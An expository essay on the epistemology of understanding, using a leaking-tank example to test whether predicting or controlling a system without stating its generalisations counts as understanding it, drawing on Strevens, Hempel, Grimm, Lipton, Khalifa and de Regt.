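# Whether Predicting a System's Behaviour Can Count as Understanding It Without Being Able to State the Generalisations

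## Predicting, planning and explaining

Philosophers of science and epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask what it means to understand an engine, an illness or the weather, and how that differs from having true beliefs about it. One of their disagreements is about prediction. Some agents correctly predict what a system will do and act on their predictions, yet cannot state any rule that the system follows, while others can state the rule but do nothing with it. The question of which agent understands the system applies to mechanics and schoolchildren as much as to computer programs.

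### A leaking tank

A small example with numbers is enough to fix the terms. A water tank leaks, and overnight it loses half of what is in it. A tap adds 2 units of water for each turn. So:

tomorrow's level = today's level ÷ 2 + 2 × turns of the tap

If today's level is 6 and the tap is given one turn, tomorrow's level is 3 + 2 = 5. The rule is a *generalisation*, a regularity that covers cases nobody has observed yet. It holds of the tank whether or not anyone has put it into words, so the regularity is distinct from the sentence that states it.

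Three agents look after the tank. The record-keeper has a notebook that lists, for each past day, the level, the number of turns (never more than three) and the next day's level. The notebook is a lookup table, a stored list of situations and responses with no rule connecting the entries. The operator has no notebook or formula and cannot say how he reaches his answers, but he has an internal model, a structure in his head that represents the tank and that he can run forward to predict what will happen. The reciter has memorised the formula and repeats it without error, but cannot apply it to a single case.

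| Question | Record-keeper | Operator | Reciter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 6, one turn: what is the level tomorrow? | 5 | 5 | no answer |
| Level 6, ten turns: what is the level tomorrow? | no entry | 23 | no answer |
| Level 6: how many turns will bring it to 9? | three, if the notebook has such a day | three | no answer |
| What rule does the tank follow? | no answer | no answer | the correct formula |

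*Prediction* means getting right, in words or in action, what a system will do. An operator who silently moves a carpet before the tank overflows has predicted the overflow. *Planning* means choosing actions by their predicted effects. To reach level 9, the operator needs to add 6 units to the 3 that will remain overnight, so he gives the tap three turns. The record-keeper can find the same plan by looking down the column for a 9, so a successful plan does not by itself prove that the planner has a generalisation. If the target is 11, which takes four turns, she cannot find the plan in the notebook.

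An *explanation* is an account of why something happens, as opposed to a report that it happens. "The level fell from 6 to 5" is a report, and "The leak let out 3 and the single turn put back only 2" is an explanation. Descriptions and predictions can both be accurate without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species correctly in every detail but explain nothing about how the bird develops or behaves. The encyclopedia's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates relevance with the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Anyone who predicts from the pills that he will not become pregnant will be right every time, but the pills don't explain why, because he would not have become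 pregnant without them either.

The reciter's formula, incidentally, is not yet an explanation of anything. It contains a "÷ 2" but no mention of a leak.

### Repairing the leak

Suppose a plumber now fixes the leak, so the tank keeps all its water and level 6 with one turn gives 8. All three agents hear about the repair before anyone has observed the repaired tank overnight. The record-keeper's entry for level 6 and one turn is still 5. The reciter's formula is now false, and she cannot correct it. Whether the operator predicts 8 depends on how his internal model is built.

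It might have two parts:

loss = today's level ÷ 2

tomorrow's level = today's level − loss + 2 × turns

Substituting the first line into the second gives the original formula. The two lines and the single formula make the same predictions whenever the tank leaks as usual, so comparing the operator's predictions with the leaking tank can't show which of them he has in his head. Their predictions differ once the leak is repaired. An operator with the two lines replaces the first with "loss = 0", leaves the second alone, and gets 6 − 0 + 2 = 8. An operator with only the single formula has no separate line for the leak to replace. The factor of one half in his formula is the net result of the water that was there and the water that escaped, and he can't tell from it how much is due to the leak. He keeps predicting 5 until he learns otherwise from new observations.

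This is an instance of a general result about systems of equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes two systems that have the same solutions, and so imply the same correlations among the measurable variables, but give different results when someone sets one variable by hand. The entry here follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in whose framework each equation represents a separate mechanism. An intervention, such as the operator's action on the leak, replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

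The philosopher Cartwright, in *A Case Study in Realism*, quotes a 1944 example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, in which a driver measures how a car's top speed on a flat dry road depends on the position of the gas pedal. The resulting rule may be very accurate, and good enough to drive the car at a chosen speed. Haavelmo would still not recommend it to someone who wanted to understand cars, because it leaves the inner mechanism "in complete mystery" and may fail as soon as any working part changes. He said that such a rule lacks autonomy. Cartwright adds that pressing the pedal really does cause the car to speed up, but that this causal relation lasts only as long as the parts of the engine stay arranged as they are. She also describes a later school of econometrics, around David Hendry, that gave up the search for inner structure and aimed directly at equations for control. On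 her account, its members thought control was easier to achieve directly than through understanding. Planning and understanding are therefore separate aims for at least some professional modellers.

A *what-if question* asks what would happen if someone changed some part of the system. The philosopher James Woodward, who analyses causes in terms of what would change under an experimental manipulation, treats answering such questions as the mark of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his condition is that an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed had the starting conditions been different. The explanation that cites the leak meets this condition. It shows that the level would have been 8 with the leak mended, 6.5 with a half-mended leak that lost only a quarter, and 7 with two turns instead of one. The colour of the tank is not part of the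 explanation, since repainting the tank would not change the level.

Some what-if questions ask for less than others. The one about ten turns takes an agent beyond the recorded days, but the fused formula is enough to answer it. The one about the repair needs more: the agent's model must contain a part that corresponds to the leak, and the agent must be able to alter that part while holding the rest fixed. A run of correct predictions about the undisturbed tank leaves this open, and the what-if question tests it. (The answer must not be on file already. A notebook that included some days with a mended tank would yield 8 with no model at all.)

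Generalisations differ in what Woodward calls *invariance*, the range of changes under which they continue to hold. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds for moderate stretching but fails once the spring breaks. Likewise, the fused formula for the tank holds for any number of turns until the water reaches the brim. In a tank 20 units deep, the formula gives a level of 23 after ten turns, but the tank overflows instead. The formula also stops holding if the tank is repaired.

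The parts of a real system may be harder to change separately than the parts of this tank. Cartwright, in *Modularity*, argues against Pearl, Woodward and others that there can be causes without separately changeable mechanisms. If mending the leak also stiffened the tap, an operator who changed only the line for the loss would make a mistake. He would also need to know how mending the leak stiffens the tap, which is harder, but is still knowledge of how the parts depend on each other.

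### Understanding why, and understanding a system

Two kinds of understanding matter here. *Understanding-why* is understanding why a particular thing is so, such as why the house burnt down or why the level fell from 6 to 5. *Objectual understanding* is understanding a whole system or subject, such as an engine or the weather. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* takes the distinction from the epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig, whose example of objectual understanding is understanding politics. It adds Stephen Grimm's suggestion that what a person understands in such cases is something like a structure whose parts depend on one another in various ways.

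A visitor who hears from the plumber that the leak took 3 units last night may well understand why the level fell without knowing what ten turns of the tap would do. Understanding the tank means having some grasp of how the level, leak and tap affect each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses the standard example of car mechanics. Those who understand how engines work can make sense of engines they have never encountered and anticipate how a change in one part will or will not affect the others.

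Most philosophers hold that understanding why something happened requires true beliefs about its cause. Someone who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring started does not understand why the house burnt down. Similarly, a man who believes that the tank loses half its water each night to evaporation, when it is actually leaking, does not understand why the level falls. Yet he will predict the level perfectly, and his predictions will not reveal his mistake until the leak is repaired. The requirement is looser for understanding a whole subject, because people credit an expert with understanding despite a few false beliefs about peripheral matters.

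### The feeling of understanding

Understanding often comes with an "aha" feeling, but that feeling is a poor guide to who understands what. The reciter may feel that such a short formula makes everything clear, while the operator, who gets the answers right, may feel nothing in particular. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and most later writers follow him. He argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often feel strongly that they understand. More ordinary people can be mistaken in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by the psychologist Frank Keil, reports that many people think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals of a bicycle drive it forward, but are quite wrong.

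Philosophers still disagree about whether the feeling of understanding has any value. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, report a range of positions among the contributors to their volume. De Regt thinks the feeling plays no role in acquiring knowledge, and Petri Ylikoski thinks it is harmful in science. Peter Lipton treats it as a possible guide to good explanations, and Grimm considers it reliable to the extent that a person's background beliefs are accurate. All of them accept that the feeling is different from understanding itself.

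Philosophers were slow to make this distinction, which partly explains why understanding dropped out of the philosophy of science for decades. It had once been central. Many scholars now think that *episteme*, the Greek word that gave epistemology its name, is closer to "understanding" than to "knowledge", because for Plato and Aristotle it involved a systematic view of a subject or a grasp of causes. Modern epistemologists focused instead on knowledge of single facts, such as that it is raining.

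In the philosophy of science, Carl Hempel went further and deliberately set understanding aside. In his 1948 model with Paul Oppenheim, an explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one law of nature among its premises. For the tank, the rule together with "level 6, one turn" entails "level 5", and the argument explains the outcome by showing that it was to be expected. Explanation and prediction are very similar on this view, since the same kind of argument can give the position of Mars last week or next year. The model doesn't include a person who grasps the argument. De Regt and colleagues describe explanation as a relation between a theory and a phenomenon, whereas understanding also involves a third term, the person who understands. Hempel concluded that talk of understanding concerns "the psychological and pragmatic aspects of explanation" and has no place in its logic.

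He did allow one respectable sense of the word, in which understanding a phenomenon means exhibiting it as a special case of a general regularity. But as de Regt and colleagues observe, he left it unclear whether the understanding lies in the logical relation or in someone's ability to exhibit it. The difference matters for the reciter, because the relation between her formula and the level of 5 holds even though she cannot exhibit it.

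Michael Scriven replied to Hempel in 1962 that understanding is no more subjective than knowledge, since both are "objectively testable and are, in fact, tested in examinations". Michael Friedman also replied, arguing in 1974 that a theory of explanation should account for the kind of understanding explanations provide. He noted that knowledge also has a psychological side, because it involves belief, yet no one thinks it merely subjective. Jaegwon Kim added that people want explanations because they want to understand. J. D. Trout nevertheless attacked the notion of understanding again in 2002 as irrelevant to knowledge and perhaps dangerous, and de Regt (2004) responded in *Making sense of understanding*. Hempel's and Trout's case is strong against the feeling of understanding, but it does not apply to an ability that an examiner can check. Work on understanding grew quickly once philosophers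 had separated the two. By then, epistemologists including Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Kvanvig had come to the topic independently, dissatisfied with how little the theory of knowledge dealt with understanding.

### Two questions

Whether an agent can understand a system by predicting it, without being able to state the generalisations, involves two questions that are easily confused. One is whether understanding a system requires having the generalisations, and the other is whether it requires being able to state them.

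The record-keeper is the test case for whether understanding requires having a generalisation. She correctly predicts whatever her notebook covers, but has no generalisation from which she derives her predictions. The operator has the generalisation, at least if his model has separable parts, but cannot put it into words, so he is the test case for whether understanding requires being able to state it. Philosophers disagree about whether he understands the system, partly because they start from different accounts of understanding. Explanationists hold that it consists in knowing or grasping a correct explanation, while manipulationists hold that it consists in being able to work with a representation of the thing understood. The reciter shows that a person can state the rule without having it in any form she can use.

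Ordinary judgement is divided on the second question. Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two cases. A chicken-sexer, who sorts day-old chicks into male and female, may know a chick's sex without being able to cite any grounds. It is much harder to accept that someone understands the American Civil War but cannot explain it or describe how its elements fit together. Grimm, however, holds that understanding, like knowledge, can be inarticulate. The war example is persuasive, but people learn about wars almost entirely through words, so a person with nothing to say about the war has probably learned nothing about it. The operator learned about his tank by turning the tap and watching the level, so his silence is much weaker evidence that he doesn't understand it.

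## The view that understanding requires an explanation

Explanationists can accept that the operator's inability to state the generalisations proves little and still deny that he understands the tank. They argue that a person can predict an outcome correctly every time without having any idea why it happens. Their best cases are students who answer every exam question correctly and still don't understand the subject.

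Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a biology student who has to predict how quickly gene variants will die out in a population. Biologists' models usually assume that every member of the population is equally likely to mate with every other. Where that assumption is badly wrong, biologists often keep it and replace the real headcount with a smaller number, the *effective population*, which makes the predictions far more accurate. The right formula for this number depends on the species and on the question. A standard one, for herds with unequal numbers of males and females, is:

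effective population = 4 × males × females ÷ (males + females)

A herd of 10 males and 90 females has an effective population size of 36, so it loses gene variants by chance about as fast as a herd of 18 males and 18 females. The student has memorised the formulas for calculations like this and the conditions for using each, and her predictions are correct. But she doesn't know why the model uses 36 when the herd has 100 animals.

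Strevens concludes that the student has only a limited understanding of why the variants die out. Her beliefs are true, and they count as knowledge because she learned them from a competent teacher. A mere predictor is worse off, because the student at least has a correct explanation written down in front of her. The example therefore counts heavily against the view that correct predictions are enough for understanding. But it doesn't support the view that a predictor falls short because it can't state the generalisations, since the student can state all her formulas.

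### Grasping an explanation

She lacks what Strevens calls *grasp*. He had set out the underlying position a decade earlier in *No Understanding without Explanation* (Strevens 2013), which defends the simple view that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. An explanation, for him, is a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as premises that entail a conclusion. Someone who grasps an explanation grasps both that its propositions are true and how they fit together. The explanation must be correct, which excludes false stories such as the creationist account in which a flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year.

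Knowing a correct explanation is not enough for understanding either. Suppose Newton's physics is true, and someone has learned from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. She knows the laws and that the entailment holds, but she can't see how Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. Strevens concludes that she doesn't understand Kepler's laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from the epistemologist Duncan Pritchard, in which someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides will keep asking questions until she sees how the pull produces them.

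In 2013 Strevens did not explain what it is to grasp an explanation, and suggested that this might be the deepest question in philosophy. He did say that people can grasp an explanation they cannot put into words, though someone else might be able to. He was replying to Peter Lipton, who had described a person who learned something from a mechanical model of the planets but could not say what it was.

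Strevens supplies the missing account in his 2024 paper. He says that to grasp a property is to be able to recognise its instances, and that a person's grasp improves as they recognise instances more accurately and across a wider range. He uses "recognise" broadly, for any inference to the conclusion that "this is one of those". People recognise 41 as a prime number, and astronomers recognise that there is a black hole at the centre of the galaxy. The person must be able to do this without help from others, so picking out trilobites in a museum only by their labels doesn't count. The biology student can work out effective populations for the cases in her textbook, but there are infinitely many others where she wouldn't know how to begin. Memorising the definition wouldn't help her unless she could use it.

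On this account, people can recognise something without being able to put it into words. Strevens points out that dog-owners can follow an explanation of why dogs have such a keen sense of smell, although few of them could define a dog and some would define it wrongly. They can still recognise a dog when they see one. He extends the idea to causes, though only in outline, so that grasping a causal structure is being able to recognise it where it occurs. An operator whose internal model has a separate part for the leak could meet this condition without putting anything into words. If he came across an unfamiliar barrel losing water through a seam, he would treat it as another leak. An operator with only the single fused formula would not meet the condition, since nothing in his model corresponds to a leak.

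Strevens refined the account because of some cases of perfect recognition. He invents the word "thrime" for a prime number between 15 and 30, and imagines a beginner who is told only that the word names some property shared by 17, 19, 23 and 29 and by no other number. The beginner will never misclassify a number, yet has almost no grasp of what a thrime is. Chicken-sexers present a similar problem. Their good grasp of what male and female chickens are comes from their general knowledge of chickens, and the faint visual cues they use to sort chicks add little to it.

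According to Strevens, the problem in both cases is that the person thinks about the property by one means and recognises it by another. The beginner thinks about thrimes using a borrowed word and recognises them using a list. Only abilities that serve both purposes count towards grasp. This requirement counts against the record-keeper, because infinitely many rules fit her list of past days, just as infinitely many properties belong to exactly those four numbers. It does not count against the operator. He has borrowed no word for what happens in the tank, so whatever enables him to represent the leak probably also enables him to keep track of it.

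### The parrot and the speaker

The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that recognition of this kind falls well short of understanding. He imagines a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may sort colours as reliably as any person, but unlike a person who reports that something is red, it doesn't know that a red thing is coloured, that it is not green, or that scarlet things are red. In a line that Strevens quotes, Brandom describes understanding a concept as "being able to place it in a network of inferential relations".

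Strevens disagrees, arguing that grasp depends on detecting a property and not on what anyone does with the information. He gives the example of a child who has just learned the definition of a prime number. She knows exactly what she is thinking about, even though she can do almost nothing with the idea except check whether a number is prime. He accepts that she has much to learn about the role of primes among the other numbers, and treats grasp as only the first step towards understanding primes.

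The disagreement matters less for things that nobody can observe directly. Physicists recognise an electric charge from its effects, such as sparks, or infer it from a cause, such as rubbing a glass rod with silk. Either way, as Strevens says, they need beliefs that connect the charge with other things. Similarly, someone who can detect a leak at the bottom of a buried tank only from the way the level drops already knows one of the leak's consequences, so the ability to recognise the leak comes with the ability to make inferences about it.

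The parrot in Brandom's example has the word but lacks the inferences, so the example shows that speaking is not sufficient for understanding. It leaves open whether speaking is necessary. Brandom thinks it is, because he takes inference to be part of a social practice in which people give each other reasons and ask for them, but the contrast between the parrot and the speaker doesn't establish that theory. The contrast supports only the requirement that an agent be able to work out what follows. The operator meets that requirement when he sees a low level, takes the leak into account and gives the tap an extra turn.

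### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is so requires both recognising the reason for it and being able to use that reason. She calls this having cognitive control over the fact and the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a person who accepts, on someone else's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. This person may have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand why giving is right, they must be able to use the connection between the two.

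Hills lists six such abilities. The table shows how they apply to the night when the level fell from 6 to 5 because the leak let out 3 units and one turn of the tap added 2.

| Ability | Example with the tank | Agent that cannot speak | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | Take in the plumber's account of the fall | Only if it understands speech or can learn by being shown | No |
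| Explain the fact in one's own words | Tell a neighbour why the level fell | No | No |
| Infer the fact from the reason | Expect 5 on finding that 3 leaked out and 2 went in | Yes | Only by looking up the day |
| Infer a similar fact from a similar reason | Expect 13 if 3 leaks out and five turns put in 10 | Yes | No |
| Supply the reason, given the fact | Trace the fall from 6 to 5 to the leak | Yes, by what it does | No |
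| Supply a similar reason, given a similar fact | With the tap shut, trace a fall from 8 to 2 to a larger hole | Yes, by what it does | No |

To follow an explanation, an agent must be able to take it in, and agents that cannot speak vary widely in this ability. A person who has lost their speech after a stroke may still understand every word the plumber says, while a crow understands none of it, though it might learn something by watching her work. The operator can speak and can follow the plumber perfectly well, but he has difficulty saying what he himself relies on.

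Whether the abilities to supply a reason require speech depends on what counts as supplying one. Requiring the agent to state the reason is a further demand for speech, but if the agent only has to identify the reason, it can do so by going to the right place. A single visit to the hole is weak evidence that it has done this, since an agent might patch the tank because patching has worked before. A better test uses two faults with the same result. Suppose the level is 6, the tap gets one turn, and the next morning the level is 4. Either the hole has grown and let out 4 units, or the tap is partly blocked and supplied only 1. An agent that checks the flow from the tap before it picks up the patch or the wrench has distinguished the two explanations without using words.

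Explaining in one's own words is the only one of Hills's abilities that is wholly out of reach for an agent that cannot speak. Having one of these abilities means being able to exercise it in appropriate circumstances, so a gagged mechanic still has this one, but the operator lacks it even without a gag. The phrase "in one's own words" helps to exclude people who have merely memorised an explanation, but the reciter already fails the tests of inference. An agent that passes all the other tests has shown that it is not merely repeating something, and it lacks only the means to tell anyone else.

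In ethics there may be a further reason to require people to state an explanation, because they often owe others a justification for what they do. But philosophers disagree about this requirement even in ethics. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's list is too narrow, and that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. One of her objections is that the list leaves no room for what people learn from their own experience. Samuel Dishaw, in *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024), discusses a view on which moral understanding consists in grasping explanations, and notes that this view does not require people to be able to articulate them. The case for requiring a stated explanation is weaker still for the operator, who does not owe the water tank a justification.

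### Understanding and reflection

Linda Zagzebski makes a different demand: "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands" (quoted in Grimm 2006, *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*). People can know something without knowing that they know it, because knowledge depends partly on facts outside the mind. But in her view, understanding means seeing how pieces of information fit together, and a person is directly aware of that connection. Pritchard makes a weaker demand, because he accepts that understanding requires truth, which nobody can check by reflection alone. He still holds that a person who understands must be able to find good grounds for the relevant beliefs by reflecting.

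Both philosophers rely mainly on the contrast between the chicken-sexer and the supposed expert on the Civil War. One case concerns knowledge and the other understanding, but the two men are also silent about different things. The chicken-sexer is silent about how he can tell that the chick is male, and nobody credits him with understanding why it is male, whereas the expert is silent about why the war went as it did. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, separates these two kinds of grounds. Someone who understands should be able to answer why-questions and what-if questions, but need not be able to convince a sceptic that her evidence is sound. The expert's silence counts against him because he seems to have no answers to the why-questions. The operator can answer what-if questions about the tank, which he does by turning the tap.

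In 2006, Grimm objected to Zagzebski that nobody can tell by reflection what the world is like. A woman opens her refrigerator, finds it dark and warm, and notices that it is unplugged. She thinks she understands why it stopped working. In fact, a short circuit broke it, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. Her state of mind would seem the same to her if she were right. Grimm argues that it doesn't help to say she at least understands that refrigerators need electricity, because that is also a claim about the world and she could be wrong about it too.

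The woman's mistake in the refrigerator case is a problem for Zagzebski's view that people troubled by sceptical doubts can trust their apparent understanding more than almost any other state. But because the woman doesn't understand, the case doesn't test Zagzebski's other claim, that anyone who really understands is aware of it. This claim is the one that casts doubt on whether the operator understands.

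A defender of Zagzebski can also weaken the demand, so that understanding only has to be accessible to conscious reflection. The argument is that people gain understanding by solving problems they care about, and that solving a difficult problem involves reflecting on how best to go about it. This version doesn't treat understanding as a guarantee against error, so the refrigerator is no longer a counterexample. But some understanding comes without any problem-solving, as when a colleague arrives late and explains that the traffic was bad. Reflecting on a method is also different from having access to a rule. The operator may reflect on his strategy and decide to picture the tank after three turns, then after four, and compare the results, but still be unable to say how the turns determine the level.

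### Infants, rats and crows

In his later paper, Grimm argues against the claim that people who understand something can always articulate what they understand, on the grounds that young children and animals understand some causes without being able to reflect on their grounds or state them. In experiments by the psychologist Susan Carey and her colleagues, infants of seven to ten months watched a beanbag fly out from behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if there was nobody behind it. In Alison Gopnik's laboratory, children of two or three worked out which blocks made a machine play music, and whether a block's shape, colour or size made the difference. Grimm also cites a 2006 study by Blaisdell and colleagues, in which rats distinguished a cause from an event that merely accompanied the effect. In other experiments, New Caledonian crows behaved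 more warily after a stick moved if they had not seen a person who could have moved it.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. An infant who had learned only that flying beanbags and people go together would also look longer at an empty space, and the crows' wariness could be explained in a similar way. The rats and the children with the machine are better evidence, because they separated a real cause from something that only accompanied it. Grimm thinks understanding requires this ability, and he pictures understanding as having a map of what depends on what.

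Thomas Hurka, a moral philosopher, writes that a dog may know that a ball is falling but cannot understand why, because it cannot connect the fall to abstract truths about why bodies fall. Grimm replies that laws help people to understand because they contain information about what depends on what. Newton's second law, for instance, gives the force for any mass and acceleration. A toddler who has found that pushing a stand brings down the toy on top of it has learned a much simpler generalisation, which she can apply to the next stand even though she cannot state it. She also does not need to know the underlying mechanism. Similarly, a cook whose eyes are watering understands that the onions are the cause and the carrots are not, even if she knows no chemistry.

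### Consciousness

If Zagzebski is right that conscious transparency is part of understanding, then a being without conscious experience understands nothing, however well it plans. The weaker demand for accessibility requires a being to be capable of conscious reflection but not to be reflecting at a given moment, so a sleeping mechanic still understands engines. Hills's list does not include experience. In 2013 Strevens said that someone who grasps that the cat is on the mat is entirely conscious of the cat, the mat and the relation between them, but in 2024 he defined grasp as an ability, which people keep when they go to sleep.

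Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, according to *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of what it could mean for an artificial system to understand something. Earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea that it does, but some recent ones think understanding depends on consciously imagining things. For example, a person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and feel that they understand this much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this is a deeper understanding of the same kind or a different kind of understanding.

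The case for requiring experience is strongest when the thing to be understood is itself an experience, such as another person's grief. Even then, Chen and colleagues suggest, experience might be a cause of understanding and not a part of it. Perhaps people must have felt love to form an adequate internal model of it, but once they have the model, their understanding consists in that model. By contrast, nobody needs to know what it is like to be a water tank to represent how it loses water. Consciousness also doesn't distinguish the operator from the record-keeper, since both are equally conscious.

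### Which agents the demands exclude

The requirements for understanding that a lookup table fails all concern cases missing from the table. Chen and colleagues compare a table of measurements of how far an object has fallen after various times with a program that calculates the distance from Newton's equation. On their imagined test, the table scores 83 per cent and the equation 76, because the equation ignores air resistance. But the equation represents how distance depends on time, and it gives an answer for times missing from the table. It therefore does better than the table on Strevens's requirement of scope, Brandom's requirement of inference and Hills's requirement that the agent handle similar cases. An agent can meet each of these requirements without speaking.

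A wordless planner whose model has a separate part for the leak is excluded only if understanding requires him to explain in his own words or to be able to consciously survey his grounds. Neither requirement follows from the simple view, and Strevens rejects the first outright. The planner with the fused formula fails because he has no explanation to grasp, and he would still fail if he learned to recite the formula.

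Those who want to keep the requirement of articulacy could apply it only to a higher grade of understanding. Grimm considers this option, modelled on Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. Animal understanding would require only a grasp of what depends on what, while reflective understanding would also require the ability to say why. Grimm doesn't object to the distinction, but he points out that articulacy would then be a requirement for one kind of understanding, not for understanding in general. He suggests that wisdom may be what requires articulacy, because people go to the wise for advice, and a wise person who couldn't give any would be of little use to them.

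## The view that a working mental model is enough

Several philosophers hold that understanding a system consists in having an internal model of what depends on what, whether or not the person can put it into words. Grimm's toddler at the stand and the operator at his tank both have this knowledge, though neither can describe it. On this view, correct predictions are not enough, since a notebook can supply those, but an explanation is not required, at least if an explanation has to be something a person could state.

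### Four benefits of an explanation

In *Understanding Without Explanation* (2009), Peter Lipton argued that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. He listed four kinds of knowledge that people gain from good explanations: knowledge of causes, of necessity (that the thing had to be so), of possibility (how else it might have come about) and of unification (how it belongs together with other things). He proposed that understanding is having such knowledge, and that an explanation is only one way to get it. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* (2013), compares explanation to burning lumber, which is only one source of heat. Lipton therefore needed an example of someone gaining each kind of knowledge without an explanation.

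Lipton illustrated knowledge of causes with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it moves backwards for some weeks. Anyone who turns the handle of an orrery can see why. The Earth runs on an inner, faster track, and as it overtakes Mars the line of sight between them swings backwards, much as a slow car seems to slide back when seen from a faster one passing it. A person who has watched this may be unable to describe it afterwards, but Lipton insists that "their understanding is real". He says the same of a scientist who has learned how a complicated machine behaves by becoming expert at using it. He thinks neither has an explanation, because an explanation has to be explicit.

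Galileo's tied weights are the case for necessity. Suppose that heavier things fall faster, so that a heavy weight falls at a speed of 8 and a light one at a speed of 4. Now tie them together. The light weight should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than 8. But the pair is also a single object, heavier than either weight alone, so it should fall faster than 8. It can't do both, and the supposition must be false. Someone who follows this argument learns that gravitational acceleration has to be independent of mass. They don't learn what it does depend on, and Lipton denies that they have an explanation, since the argument only derives a contradiction from the opposite view. (Some philosophers doubt that it achieves even that, and think Galileo made the opposite view implausible without proving it impossible.)

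Lipton's example for possibility is a rigged boxing match. Baker, the much better boxer, has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. A spectator who knows about the deal and missed the fifth round knows that Able would have won anyway, even though she doesn't know what caused his win. For unification, Lipton turned to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described how scientists learn from model solutions. They come to see a new problem as similar to an old one, often without being able to say how, and so they know by analogy that the two belong together.

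Of these cases, only the person at the orrery and the scientist with the machine are in the operator's situation, because they know the cause but can't put it into words. Galileo's reader and the boxing spectator can say what they know, but they don't know the cause.

### Whether an explanation would always be better

Khalifa accepts that the people in Lipton's cases understand something, but he argues that explanation is still the ideal by which to measure their understanding. For every way of understanding a thing without an explanation, he claims, some correct and reasonably good explanation would provide all of the same understanding and more. A spectator who knows about both the deal and the punch understands Able's win better than one who knows only about the deal. A physicist who knows that acceleration results from the net forces on an object understands more than Galileo's reader,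 who has only ruled out a wrong answer. Kuhn's scientists either have an explanation already, because they tacitly have a general pattern of explanation, or would be better off with such a pattern. One such pattern is that a cell fails because an outside agent, such as a virus or a bacterium, entered it through some pathway and disrupted it.

Khalifa discusses the case of Dan, who has learned that flipping a switch starts and stops an oscillator, though he may have no word for either. Emily can do everything Dan can, and she can also say what the switch does. Khalifa argues that if explaining takes words, then Emily knows something Dan doesn't, namely that a certain English sentence describes what the switch does. If explaining doesn't take words, then Dan already has an explanation. Khalifa supports the second option with the case of Fred, who is mute and explains the oscillator in sign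 language. When Dan flips the switch on purpose to show a friend how the device works, he is doing something very similar in an improvised language.

The argument about Emily is weak. Her extra knowledge is about English, and Dan could acquire it by learning a few words, without finding out anything new about the oscillator. Khalifa answers that expression and understanding are hard to separate, and mentions students who complain that their essays don't show how well they understand the material. Teachers are right to be sceptical of them, but those students were taught in words and had practised writing about the subject, so a bad essay is better evidence against them than silence is against Dan. The argument about Fred is much stronger, and it supports the operator's case. If showing someone how a thing works can be a way of explaining it, explanationists have no reason to exclude the operator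 because he can't state the generalisations, and Lipton and Khalifa differ mainly over whether to call what he has an explanation.

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, argues against the claim that explanation is the ideal. In his example, a student learns from her teacher that acceleration depends on net forces. Later she hears Aristotle's rival account, that heavier things fall faster, and cannot tell which is right. Then she reads the thought experiment about the tied weights and can dismiss Aristotle's account. She now understands falling bodies better, although the explanation she knows has not changed, so the thought experiment gave her something the explanation had not. Kelp adds that a better or more complete explanation would leave her with the same problem, because even the best explanation would not show her that it was the best.

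Khalifa had tried to preempt this objection. He argued that someone who can't rule out rival explanations has only made a lucky guess, like a doctor who names the right disease without excluding the others, and that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Kelp replies that people come to know explanations by hearing them from reliable teachers, long before they can refute every alternative. He seems right. Khalifa can still make the more modest claim that a student with both the explanation and the thought experiment understands more than one with the thought experiment alone. But Lipton could agree with this and keep his view, since the second student may still understand, even if less well.

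### From theories to mental models

On De Regt's own account, which he first proposed with Dennis Dieks in 2005, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without making exact calculations. Researchers have since based a benchmark for machines on this idea.

The leaking tank illustrates this ability. Suppose the tap gets one turn every day. When the tank is very full, more water leaks out than the tap puts in, so the level falls. When it is nearly empty, less leaks out than the tap puts in, so the level rises. The level must therefore settle somewhere in between, and opening the tap further will make it settle higher. This reasoning takes no arithmetic, though arithmetic would show that a tank starting at 6 goes to 5, then 4.5, then 4.25, and ends up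 very close to 4. Someone who can calculate each day's level correctly but is surprised to find it settling has not met de Regt's criterion. The operator may well meet the part of it that concerns consequences, since he sees the water dropping, leaves the tap alone and waits.

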